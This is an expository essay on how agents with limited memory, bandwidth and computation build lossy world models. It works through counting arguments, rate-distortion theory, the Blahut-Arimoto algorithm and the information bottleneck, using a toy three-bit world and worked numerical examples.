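# Lossy and coarse-grained world models for agents of limited capacity

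## What a limited agent is and why it must leave things out

A world model is anything an agent stores internally that lets it anticipate its surroundings, such as a weather service's equations, a driver's memory of a town, or the parameters of a learning program. An agent that is a small part of its world has no room for a full copy of that world, so its model omits most of the detail. A model is lossy if it doesn't contain enough information to recover the exact detailed state of the world. The usual way to build a lossy model is coarse-graining, which maps many detailed states of the world to one state of the model. For example, a thermometer gives the same reading for a vast number of different arrangements of air molecules.

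Much of the theory of rational choice starts from an agent that doesn't have to leave anything out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside her environment and is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The section on Emmy's beliefs also circulates separately as *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

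### The counting argument

In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define an agent in a way that makes its limits explicit. At each step, an agent receives an observation and produces an action. Its state is the complete configuration of everything inside it, including memory, parameters and learning rule. A bounded agent has a finite set of states, a starting state, an update rule that computes the next state from the current state and the latest action and observation, and a policy that maps the current state to probabilities for the next action. The agent's size is its number of states. Learning needs no separate component, because an agent that revises its own policy is moving from one state to another.

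The number of bits a system can store is the base-2 logarithm of its number of possible states. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the example of a relay, which has two stable positions and stores one bit. N relays have 2^N joint positions and store N bits. An agent with m bits of internal state therefore has at most 2^m states, so it can tell apart at most 2^m situations. If the world can present more situations than that, at least two of them must put the agent in the same state. If the world takes n bits to describe, each agent state must stand for at least 2^(n−m) world states on average. For example, an agent with 10 bits in a 20-bit world has 1,024 states for 1,048,576 situations, an average of 1,024 situations per state.

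The same counting argument applies to the past. With one binary observation per step, there are 2^t possible histories after t steps, so the 10-bit agent must have merged some of them by the eleventh step. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for automata that run inside an unbounded environment.

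When two histories lead to the same state, the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities after either one, because its policy depends only on the state. The update rule also depends on the past only through the state, so the two histories keep sharing a state as long as the later observations and actions are the same. The agent can recover the lost distinction only if later observations reveal it again.

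The raw count leaves out a second restriction, which is that an agent with enough memory to store an answer sometimes doesn't have enough to keep it up to date. Suppose an agent wants to remember whether a lamp has been on more often than off. The answer is a single bit, but no agent can maintain it with a single bit of memory. To know whether one more "off" changes the answer, the agent needs the running difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit. Abel and colleagues make the general point that rules that update a state step by step form a strictly smaller class than functions from whole histories to states.

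### The three-bit world

A very small world is enough to work through most of the questions about lossy models. It contains a season, a light and a coin, which are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The world therefore has eight states, and a full description takes 3 bits. An agent in this world chooses between two actions, and the season determines which one is rewarded.

| Variable | Chance that it keeps its value at the next step | Affects the payoff |
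|---|---|---|
| Season | 0.9 | Yes |
| Light | 0.99 | No |
| Coin | 0.5 (a fresh toss each step) | No |

This is a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The table of transition probabilities therefore fully describes how the world behaves. For instance, the chance that the season two steps from now matches the present one is the chance of no change plus the chance of two changes, or 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

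An agent with one bit of storage has two states to represent eight situations. If it records only the season, this coarse-graining merges the eight situations into two groups of four and loses 2 of the 3 bits needed to identify the exact situation.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Bits of memory are easy to count, but measuring how useful a memory is requires three more quantities from information theory.

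Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of a random variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values. The season has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. Chodrow (2017) shows in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* that a variable with k possible values reaches its highest entropy, log k, exactly when all the values are equally likely. Any regularity lowers the entropy. Once an observer knows the present season, the next one has probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the remaining entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

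Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, as Crutchfield and Feldman define it in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. The averaging matters because a particular observation can leave someone less certain than before. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits between the present season and the next, and 1 − 1 = 0 bits between one toss of the coin and the next.

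The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed per observation when predicting with one distribution, q, while another, p, is true: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). A forecaster who gives even odds on the next season, when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, uses 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 extra bits a step. This equals the mutual information because, as Shalizi points out in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, mutual information is a special case of the divergence. It is the number of extra bits needed to predict one variable while ignoring the other.

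The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also asymmetric. If the roles are swapped, so that the truth is even odds and the forecast is 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence rises to 0.737 bits.

Chodrow uses a deck of cards to show that the divergence is also the rate at which evidence accumulates against a wrong model. A player believes that all four suits are equally common, but somebody has removed the black cards. The divergence is 1 bit per card (0.69 in the natural-logarithm units that Chodrow uses). If the player's belief were true, the probability of 100 draws all being red would be about 10⁻³⁰. When a model's divergence from the truth is small, it can take many more observations to show that the model is wrong.

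### Storage, transmission and computation

The word "capacity" covers three limits, and an agent can be generously supplied on one of them and starved on another.

The counting argument limits the agent's storage, which Abel and colleagues measure by the number of states. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar and colleagues instead cap the mutual information between the agent's state and the history of observations. A state with 2^m possible values can carry at most m bits about the past, but a large memory full of irrelevant noise may carry almost nothing. This measure of content is closer to what a theorist wants to know, but it is harder to use because, as Lewandowski and colleagues object, researchers can seldom measure or enforce it outside simple cases that they can solve analytically.

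A transmission limit is the number of bits a channel can carry per second. In Shannon's simplest case, a teletype has 32 symbols, each carrying 5 bits, so a machine that sends n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. When symbols take different lengths of time, he counts the distinct signals, N(T), that fit into a period T and takes the limit of log N(T)/T as T grows. For telegraphy, whose dots, dashes and spaces differ in length, this gives 0.539 bits per unit of time. An agent's channel may be a sense organ, a sensor or a link between two of its own parts. The three-bit world produces about 1.55 bits of new information at each step (1 from the coin, 0.469 from the season and 0.081 from the light). An agent whose sensor passes one bit per step cannot keep up with that world, even with unlimited memory.

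Limited computation restricts what an agent can work out from the information it already has. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to an action, from the agent program that implements it. A theorist can define the function without computing its outputs, but an agent needs time to run the program. For example, a few lines of code determine every digit of pi, but a person can memorise those lines without being able to state the millionth digit.

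Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might know the true physics of its world and the initial conditions, yet still be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty. It does not fit the standard Bayesian account of belief, in which an agent gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the agent then observed. If the agent cannot work out what probability the hypothesis gave to the observation, it cannot tell how much the observation supports the hypothesis. A shortage of computation therefore impairs learning as well as forecasting, and extra storage would not fix this.

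### What the counting argument proves

The argument proves only that an agent with fewer states than there are situations to tell apart will treat some of those situations alike.

The size of a perfect map depends on how many states the territory could be in, and physical size is a poor guide to that number. A wall of a million tiles that must all be the same colour, black or white, has two possible states, so one bit describes it completely. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, which treats the problems of agents like Emmy as problems of discarding information well, Wentworth makes an exception for such cases, since a territory with enough symmetry could have a perfect map much smaller than itself. Wentworth doubts that many real systems qualify, and gives the position of every atom in the streets of New York as an example that doesn't. This seems right for the full microscopic state, but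 it is less obvious for the laws that govern the state, which may be short even where the state is enormous.

That difference exposes a tension in Demski and Garrabrant. They introduce Emmy as unable to store even one valid hypothesis about how her world works. Later they allow that a small agent might contain the right world-model after all, depending on how one defines the terms. The two statements fit together if the first concerns a model whose consequences the agent can actually use and the second concerns a bare description. Counting alone supports neither of them. To conclude that every model a small agent holds must be false, one would have to add that the world has no short exact description, and that is a claim about the world. (The self-reference problem is a further difficulty: a complete model would have to include the agent, model and all.)

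The argument also doesn't determine what to keep. Suppose the one-bit agent records whether season, light and coin add up to an even number. This fills its memory and again merges eight states into two groups of four, so counting states doesn't distinguish this agent from one that remembers the season. But the coin makes the sum equally likely to be even or odd whatever the season and light are, so the stored bit carries no information about the season or the light, now or at any later step.

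### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and assigns a probability to each. Theorists commonly assume realizability, which means that the learner gives a nonzero initial probability to the process that generates the observations. This assumption is often unjustified for a limited agent in a complicated world, because the true process may be too large to appear on any list the agent can hold or use.

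Even if none of its hypotheses is true, an agent can limit how far it falls behind the best of them by forecasting with their weighted average. If π(h) is the initial weight on hypothesis h, the average assigns any sequence of observations at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns it. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total penalty, in bits, exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/π(h)). With 1,024 hypotheses of equal initial weight, the agent's total penalty is never more than 10 bits above that of the best one, however long the run.

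Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong. The agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever. Its stated confidence may not match how often it is right, its estimates of averages and hidden variables may be bad, and it may misidentify what causes what. The first failure can happen with the coin in the three-bit world if the agent has only two hypotheses, that the coin shows 1 with probability 0.6 and that it does so with probability 0.4. Each toss multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favor of one hypothesis or the other. Since the coin is fair, the odds wander at random, and the agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, without end. Yet its expected log loss is at most about 0.03 bits per toss higher than that of someone who knows the coin is fair. An agent can therefore predict fairly well and still hold worthless beliefs about why its predictions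 work. So learning with a misspecified model, one that does not contain the process generating the data, is a subject in its own right.

Making the list longer does not remove the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, weighs every computable environment, so it predicts as well as any computable predictor up to a fixed loss. But AIXI is uncomputable, and it avoids the problem by being much larger than anything it has to learn about. Even then, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, the proofs that its actions are good, as opposed to its predictions, assume realizability.

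### Judging a map by the questions it answers

If a model cannot reproduce the world exactly, it has to be judged by some other standard. Wentworth proposes judging a map by the questions people can reliably answer with it. A street map of New York omits street widths, potholes and water mains, but someone can still use its scale to reliably estimate the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum. An engineer can treat 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts on a chip as the same logical zero and still predict the circuit's outputs correctly, except in rare cases of noise. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas very precisely from a few summary figures, such as the number of particles and their average energy.

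Wentworth uses these cases to pose a design problem, which is to construct, for a given territory and class of queries, the map that discards as much as possible while still answering those queries accurately. Wentworth argues from examples and does not claim a proof. Under this proposal, an omission counts as an error only if it spoils an answer somebody wants, so one can in principle calculate whether a missing detail matters.

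The difficulty is then choosing which queries the model should answer. A map drawn for pedestrians doesn't help a crew that has to dig up a water main, and an agent that needs both kinds of answer must either store a more detailed map or keep two maps consistent with each other. Demski and Garrabrant warn that models at different levels of detail may seriously contradict one another, and that a contradiction may be harmless or may mean that one of the models needs revision. Publishing a map can also change the place it describes, as when a map recommends a quiet road and enough drivers take it to make it busy.

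The three-bit world, where an agent has one bit of memory, is the smallest example of this problem. The agent could store the season, which determines its payoff; the light, which rarely changes; the coin; or some mixture of the three. Which should it store, and by what standard?

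## How many bits a given accuracy requires

Whether the one-bit agent should store the season, the light or the coin depends on what counts as an error. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon introduced in 1948 and made precise in 1959, defines this with a distortion function d(x, y), which measures how bad it is to represent the world state x by the model state y. If the agent only needs the season, d is 0 when y has the correct season and 1 otherwise, regardless of the light and the coin. For a quantity such as temperature, engineers often use the squared error, (x − y)².

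The next task is to find the fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below a chosen level D. A code takes a block of n states, replaces it with one of M codewords, and later turns the codeword back into n estimates. Its rate is (log₂ M)/n bits per state. Nobody could search through all possible codes of all lengths, but Shannon showed that a much smaller search gives the same answer. It runs over channels, which are tables of probabilities p(y|x) that state x ends up represented as y:

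R(D) = min I(X;Y), over all channels with average distortion at most D.

*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that the mutual information between the source X and its reconstruction Y is minimized because the encoder has to supply everything that Y reveals about X. The limit on distortion ensures accuracy, so the remaining task is to find the channel that meets this limit with the least mutual information.

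Shannon proved that codes can achieve any rate above R(D) and none below it. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) formalizes the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Shannon's theorem assumes that the states are independent draws from a known distribution. It also doesn't account for how much computation a code needs, as *Towards Empirical Sandwich Bounds on the Rate-Distortion Function* (2021) points out, so it applies to an agent's storage or transmission capacity but not its capacity to compute.

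R(D) never increases with D, because any channel that meets a strict limit on distortion also meets a looser one. It is also convex, meaning that each further equal reduction in distortion requires at least as many additional bits as the last. Abin, Gohari and Eckford (2026), in *Subjective Distortion*, prove convexity by time-sharing. An agent can use a low-rate, inaccurate code for part of a block and a high-rate, accurate code for the rest. Its rate and distortion are then weighted averages of those of the two codes, so the curve cannot rise above a straight line between two of its points. *A Revisit to Rate-distortion Theory via Optimal Weak Transport* (2025) quotes a lemma by Imre Csiszár that establishes both properties under weak assumptions, chiefly that every state has some representation with distortion arbitrarily close to zero.

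### The cost of naming the season

When X is a fair bit, such as the season, we can derive the whole curve in a few steps. Let Z be 1 when the model's value Y is wrong and 0 when it is right. The mutual information is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains given Y. Since H(X) is fixed at 1 bit, the channel with the least mutual information leaves as much uncertainty about X as the error limit allows.

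Given Y, the only thing uncertain about X is whether Y is wrong, so H(X|Y) = H(Z|Y). Knowing Y cannot raise the average uncertainty about Z, so H(Z|Y) ≤ H(Z). And Z equals 1 with probability at most D, so for D up to one half its entropy is at most H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). The rate is therefore at least 1 − H(D). A channel that flips the bit with probability D, whatever its value, achieves exactly this, so

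R(D) = 1 − H(D) for D ≤ 1/2.

Beyond that point the rate is zero, because a guess is right half the time. The same argument gives a rate of H(p) − H(D) for a bit that equals 1 with probability p, as long as D is no larger than the smaller of p and 1 − p.

| Season named correctly | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.189 |
| 89% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.919 |
| 100% | 1 |

The number of bits required for 90% accuracy equals the mutual information between one season and the next, because the previous season, used as a description of the present one, is wrong 10% of the time. An agent that remembers only the previous season holds the minimum information needed for 90% accuracy, although that memory takes a full bit to store.

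The table treats each season as an independent draw, as if the agent had to describe the present season in many separate worlds. Following a single world over time takes fewer bits, because a perfect running record needs only the 0.469 bits of new information that the season produces at each step.

### Continuous quantities and reverse water-filling

An exact temperature would take infinitely many bits, so some error is unavoidable. If the quantity has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ² and the distortion is squared error, then

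R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D < σ²,

and zero otherwise, since always reporting the mean already gives an average squared error of σ².

The derivation resembles the one for the fair bit but uses differential entropy, h, a version of entropy for continuous quantities. The mutual information is h(X) − h(X|Y). Subtracting a known number from X doesn't change its uncertainty, so h(X|Y) equals h(X − Y|Y), which is at most h(X − Y), the entropy of the error. Among errors with mean square D, a Gaussian one has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πeD). Subtracting this from the entropy of X, ½ log₂(2πeσ²), gives the formula, ½ log₂(σ²/D).

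For a Gaussian variable, each extra bit divides the mean squared error by four and so halves the typical error. If the variable is a temperature with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, getting the typical error down to 1 degree takes 3 bits, and getting it down to half a degree takes 4. Other distributions with the same variance need no more bits than the Gaussian to reach the same accuracy.

A model usually has to describe several quantities at once. If they are independent and Gaussian, and the agent wants to keep the sum of their squared errors within a limit, the best allocation is reverse water-filling, which sets a common level θ. Each quantity whose variance σ² is above θ gets ½ log₂(σ²/θ) bits, enough to bring its error down to θ. A quantity with variance below θ gets no bits, and the model uses its mean. The agent raises or lowers θ until the errors add up to the limit.

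For example, three components with variances 16, 4 and 0.5 receive 2, 1 and 0 bits when θ = 1, and the total error is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Giving one bit to each would also use 3 bits but leave a total error of 4 + 1 + 0.125 = 5.125. The third component gets no bits because even its first fraction of a bit would remove less error than the same fraction given to either of the others. If the agent can tolerate a total error of 8.5, θ rises to 4, and the first component gets 1 bit and the others get none.

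*Waterfilling Theorems in the Time-Frequency Plane for the Heat Channel* (2014) applies the same argument to a signal with infinitely many Gaussian components. Only finitely many have variances above the level, so the model can omit the rest.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

For most sources and distortion functions, no simple formula gives the number of bits required. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a numerical method in 1972. It minimizes I(X;Y) + s·E[d(X,Y)], where I(X;Y) is information measured in natural-logarithm units, E denotes the average, and s is the weight given to error.

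1. Choose s, and let q(y), the frequency with which the model uses each state y, be equal for all y.
2. For each world state x, make p(y|x) proportional to q(y)·e^(−s·d(x,y)), and scale the results so that they add up to 1. This favors model states that are already common and penalizes those that represent x badly.
3. Recompute q(y) as the frequency with which the new channel produces y, which is Σ p(x) p(y|x).
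4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing. The final rate and average distortion are one point on the curve, and other values of s give other points.

In the season example with e^(−s) = 1/9, step 2 assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct season and 0.1 to the wrong one. Step 3 leaves q at one half for each season, so the method finishes immediately with D = 0.1 and a rate of 0.531 bits.

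If the second season occurs only 30% of the time, the method takes more steps. The frequency with which the model outputs that season starts at 0.5, falls to 0.34, 0.285 and 0.264, and settles at 0.25. The best model therefore outputs the rare season less often than it occurs. The error rate is again 10%, but the model now needs only 0.412 bits.

Each step lowers the objective or leaves it unchanged, and Krishnamachari finds that the method usually reaches machine precision in 20 to 50 rounds for a single biased bit. However, the method needs a table with an entry for every pair of world state and model state. For a 20-bit world with equally detailed model states, the table has about a trillion entries, so an agent with little computing capacity could not use the method to design its own model of such a world.

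### The choice of distortion measure

All of these results assume that the distortion function has already been chosen. If a designer has no particular purpose in mind, they might count every wrong bit in the three-bit world equally. With one bit of capacity, the optimal model then uses a third of a bit for each variable and gets each one right about 83% of the time. If only the season counts, one bit is enough to get the season right every time. Each model is optimal for its own distortion function, but the first gives the agent the wrong season about one time in six.

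Squared error can be just as misleading, because reverse water-filling drops the components that vary least, whatever their consequences. A road temperature that varies by only one degree around freezing may matter more to a driver than an air temperature that varies by ten. The designer can correct for this by weighting the errors, but must first know what matters.

A better measure of accuracy can greatly reduce the number of bits required. Ordinary image compressors are designed to preserve what a person would see, even when only an algorithm will use the image. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) instead derives the bit rate needed to preserve performance on every prediction task whose answer stays the same under a chosen set of changes to the image. The compressor trained on this principle used less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG used on ImageNet, a large collection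 of labelled photographs, without making classification worse. But the guarantee doesn't cover tasks whose answers depend on the chosen changes. If those changes include recoloring, for example, the compressor may discard color, making it impossible to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one in the compressed image.

### Long blocks and immediate action

Codes approach the limit R(D) as their blocks get longer, but codes with short blocks can do much worse. Krishnamachari considers a code that compresses two fair bits into one by discarding the second. It uses half a bit per symbol and gets 25% of the symbols wrong, whereas the limit at that rate is 11%. He shows that no code that compresses two bits into one does better.

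Longer blocks help because a codeword can describe several symbols jointly. Suppose the agent has one bit to describe the seasons in three separate worlds. It can record which season is in the majority and name that one for all three. In two of the eight possible cases all three seasons agree and it makes no error, and in the other six it gets one season wrong. The error rate is again 25%, but the agent now uses a third of a bit per season instead of half a bit. The theoretical minimum for this accuracy is 0.189 bits per season.

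Some blocks from a biased source are harder to compress than others, so a code needs extra rate to handle them. This extra rate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the block length. For example, if each bit equals 1 with probability 0.3 and at most one block in ten may exceed a 10% error rate, the limit for long blocks is 0.412 bits per symbol. Krishnamachari's approximation adds about 0.07 bits per symbol for blocks of 100 and 0.007 for blocks of 10,000. With a fair bit, all blocks are equally hard to compress and the extra rate shrinks faster.

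An agent that has to act now cannot wait 100 seasons before encoding the first. If it stores a single season in a noiseless memory, it must use either one whole bit or none. It could average half a bit by recording every second season and guessing the others, but it would then be right only 75% of the time and could not reach the 89% in the table.

When the limit comes from noise, however, an agent can sometimes reach the R(D) curve without coding in blocks or waiting. A sensor that reports the season immediately but gets it wrong 11% of the time carries half a bit per use. An agent that believes this sensor is right 89% of the time, which is exactly on the curve. Abin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that codes that handle one symbol at a time can be optimal, which suggests that organisms might reach these limits too. Such codes are optimal only when the channel's noise matches the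 distortion function. So whether R(D) is realistic for an agent that acts immediately depends on whether its capacity is limited by its number of memory states or by noise in its senses.

### When earlier actions change the cost

The standard theory also assumes that the loss from an error depends only on the present state and its representation. Abin and colleagues study cases where it also depends on the previous action. For example, an animal that has just eaten gains less from more food and more from water. They write the loss as d(xᵢ, yᵢ, yᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the current state, yᵢ the current action and yᵢ₋₁ the previous one. Their agent can obtain at most R bits per step about a sequence of independent states, and they let it choose that information in advance, so their results give an upper limit on how well any real agent could do.

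R(D) is still decreasing and convex, but searching over channels for a single state no longer gives its value. The exact formula involves infinitely long sequences and is generally impossible to compute, so Abin and colleagues find upper and lower bounds. When the previous action has no effect on the cost, the bounds are equal and give Shannon's result.

Their numerical example is a simplified model of bacteria that must guess which of two sugars will be available. A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1, and switching from action 0 to action 1 adds a loss of c because the cell has to start up new machinery. To get a lower bound, they let the agent choose which previous action is used to calculate its loss. The agent can always choose action 1, as if the machinery were already running, and avoid the switching loss. The bound is therefore 1 − H(D), however large c is.

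The true number of bits required must depend on c, at least at high accuracy. An agent that knows every state and always matches it would switch from 0 to 1 in a quarter of the steps, for an average penalty of c/4 per step. When c is greater than 1, the agent does better to ignore a single 1 between two 0s, so it no longer needs to know about every change. Which information is useful then depends on what the agent has already done, a problem that becomes central once its actions also affect the world.

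### Perception in a richer environment

In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2017) use R(D) to study whether organisms need more capacity to cope with a more complex environment. Their model environment has N equally likely states, and its complexity is log N. Correct perception causes no distortion, and they draw the distortion for each possible confusion at random. An organism's total loss is D + r/β, where D is its average distortion, r is the rate at which it takes in information, and β measures how efficiently it does so.

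The number of bits an organism needs depends on how much average distortion it can tolerate relative to the minimal confound, which is the smallest distortion that mistaking one environmental state for another can cause. As the number of states N grows, the bits needed approach a constant if the tolerated distortion is above the minimal confound, but grow in proportion to log N if it is below. Marzen and DeDeo ran the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on random environments and found this change at the predicted point.

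The number of bits needed for a given accuracy does not keep growing with the number of states, N. Suppose a fraction P of confusions between states carry a penalty below D. Each state then has about N × P harmless synonyms, states that the organism can confuse with it for a penalty below D, and one percept can serve for all of them. Specifying a state exactly takes log₂ N bits, but specifying it up to a synonym takes about log₂(1/P) bits, regardless of N. If the penalties follow an exponential distribution starting at zero and the organism tolerates 1% of the penalty for random guessing, P is about 0.00995 and the upper bound is 6.6 bits. At 0.1%, it is 10 bits. The organisms in the simulations needed considerably fewer. Very large penalties for some confusions make no difference, provided that enough harmless ones remain.

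Below the minimal confound, there are no such synonyms. Suppose the least harmful confusion has a penalty of 1, the average confusion has a penalty of 2, and the organism tolerates an average penalty of 0.5. Marzen and DeDeo's bounds then imply that, in a large environment, the organism needs between 0.5 and 0.75 more bits each time the number of states doubles. To stay at this accuracy, it must keep making its perception more efficient as its environment grows. Marzen and DeDeo predict that if the environment grows faster than evolution can improve β, organisms will end up near the threshold, barely able to make the least important distinctions. Predators would then struggle to tell toxic species apart, and a harmless mimic would only need to resemble a toxic species about as closely as two toxic species resemble each other.

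This is a theoretical prediction, and the paper contains no measurements of real organisms. It also leaves out the resources needed to use the codebook, the table that assigns states to percepts, which grows with N even when the rate doesn't. In the earlier *Weak Universality in Sensory Tradeoffs* (2016), Marzen and DeDeo found that R(D) in large environments depends only on coarse statistics, which may explain how an organism can manage with a number of sensory neurons fixed by its genes. The organism would still have to learn or inherit the codebook.

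The result also depends on the number of harmless synonyms growing in proportion to N. Marzen and DeDeo show that it still holds when the costs are somewhat correlated, but fails for a single Gaussian quantity with squared error, where a wider range of values always requires more bits for the same accuracy. In the three-bit world, each added coin that has no effect on the payoff doubles the number of states, but an agent still needs only one bit to choose correctly. If each new variable decided the payoff of a separate choice, an agent would need another bit for each one to get every choice right.

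## Choosing what to remember in order to predict

Rate-distortion theory gives the number of bits needed for a given accuracy, but only after someone has chosen a distortion function. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argue that choosing this function arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features matter. In their main example, speech, a transcript needs far fewer bits than the sound wave and loses none of the words, but it is virtually impossible to write down the "correct" distortion function for sound waves. It is easier to name a second variable that the compressed signal should carry information about. The compressor then keeps the words and drops the voice if that variable is the transcript, but keeps the voice if the variable is the speaker's identity.

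### The bottleneck equations

Let X be the signal, Y the relevant variable and T the compressed memory, which the agent computes from X alone, perhaps with some randomness. The information bottleneck method looks for the probabilities p(t|x) that minimize

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes memory use and the second rewards information about Y, so β is the maximum number of bits of memory worth using to gain one more bit about Y. Because T comes from X alone, it cannot hold more information about Y than it holds about X. An empty memory is therefore at least as good as any other when β is at most 1.

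An agent that keeps only t and forgets x loses I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) bits about Y. This loss is the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the forecast from x and the forecast from t. Since I(X;Y) doesn't depend on the memory, minimizing the bottleneck objective is the same as minimizing I(X;T) plus β times the average divergence. This is a rate-distortion problem in which the distortion measure is the divergence, which follows from the objective and isn't chosen separately. In the three-bit world, with the next step as Y, the divergence is 6.50 bits for a forecast from the wrong light, 2.54 bits for one from the wrong season, and zero for one from the wrong coin.

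*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review of the method, notes that intuition seems to have motivated the original use of mutual information. Researchers later connected it to coding under logarithmic loss, which is log₂(1/q) bits when the forecast gave probability q to what happened.

The best memory satisfies three equations at once:

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x)

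p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), summed over x

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t), summed over x

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the divergence is in bits. The first equation has the same form as the channel update in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, with the divergence as the distortion. In the third equation, a memory state's forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts for the situations that state represents.

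The designer solves the equations by applying them in turn, as in that algorithm, with an extra step that updates the forecasts. Tishby and colleagues prove that the iteration converges, but different starting points can lead to different solutions, so the designer has to try several. An empty memory satisfies all three equations at every β, so an iteration that starts with an empty memory never changes it.

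### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is a function of the data, and it is sufficient for Y if it keeps all the information the data contain about Y. For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. A minimal sufficient statistic also merges every pair of situations it can without losing information about Y.

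As β grows without limit, even a tiny divergence incurs too large a penalty, so the memory separates any two situations that support different forecasts. The term I(X;T) still penalizes separating situations that support the same forecast. In the limit, T is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic, and I(X;T) equals the entropy of that statistic. In the three-bit world, T keeps the season and the light, which take 2 bits.

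An exact statistic often compresses very little, because few situations lead to exactly the same forecast. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) presents the bottleneck as a response to this problem. At a finite β, the memory can merge situations whose forecasts are similar but not identical. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the greatest achievable I(T;Y) as a concave function of I(X;T), so each additional bit of memory adds no more relevant information than the previous one.

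### How much of the past is worth keeping

For an agent that wants to predict, X is the past and Y is the future, which gives the past-future bottleneck. The minimal sufficient statistics are then the causal states of the next section, as *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) explained soon after the method appeared. A memory may take more bits to store than it provides about the future, and it can provide at most the predictive information, which is the mutual information between past and future.

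Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, show that this quantity grows more slowly than the record of the past. Let S(N) be the entropy of a record of N steps. The information that N past steps give about M future steps is

S(N) + S(M) − S(N + M),

the bits needed to describe the two stretches separately minus the bits needed to describe them together. If the statistics of the process don't change over time, S(N) has a part proportional to N and a remainder that grows more slowly. The proportional part cancels in the subtraction. When the future is unlimited, only the remainder of S(N) is left.

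In the three-bit world, the first step takes 3 bits to record and each later step adds 1.55, so S(N) = 1.55N + 1.45. The predictive information is 1.45 bits, however long the record. After 100 steps the record contains about 156 bits, and less than 1% of that helps predict the future. The predictive fraction shrinks towards zero in any process that keeps producing new information at a steady rate. In a perfectly regular cycle, the record soon stops gaining information, and all the information in it is predictive.

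Bialek and colleagues simulated chains of a billion spins, small magnets that point up or down, to illustrate three ways the remainder can behave. When neighboring spins interacted with the same strength throughout the chain, the remainder was constant. When that strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, the remainder grew logarithmically. When distant spins also interacted, with strengths that again changed at random, it grew as a power of the length. The total entropy grew in proportion to length in all three chains, so it didn't distinguish them.

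When predictive information is bounded, a longer record eventually stops improving predictions. A predictor needs to store only the phase of a periodic process or the present state of a Markov process, so it can forecast either as well as possible with fixed storage. The predictive information of a Markov process is at most the logarithm of its number of states.

When a process has a fixed number of unknown parameters, K, its predictive information grows logarithmically, as about (K/2) log₂ N bits plus a constant. The typical error in estimating a parameter shrinks as 1/√N, so each doubling of the record adds another half bit about each parameter. Suppose the coin in the three-bit world has an unknown but permanent bias. Its past tosses now help predict future ones, and an agent can summarize them by counting heads. If all biases are equally likely at first, an exact count for 1,000 tosses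 takes about 10 bits to store but carries only a little over 4 bits about future tosses. An agent with fixed storage would have to round the count, but predictive information grows so slowly that the agent would lose little of it for a long time.

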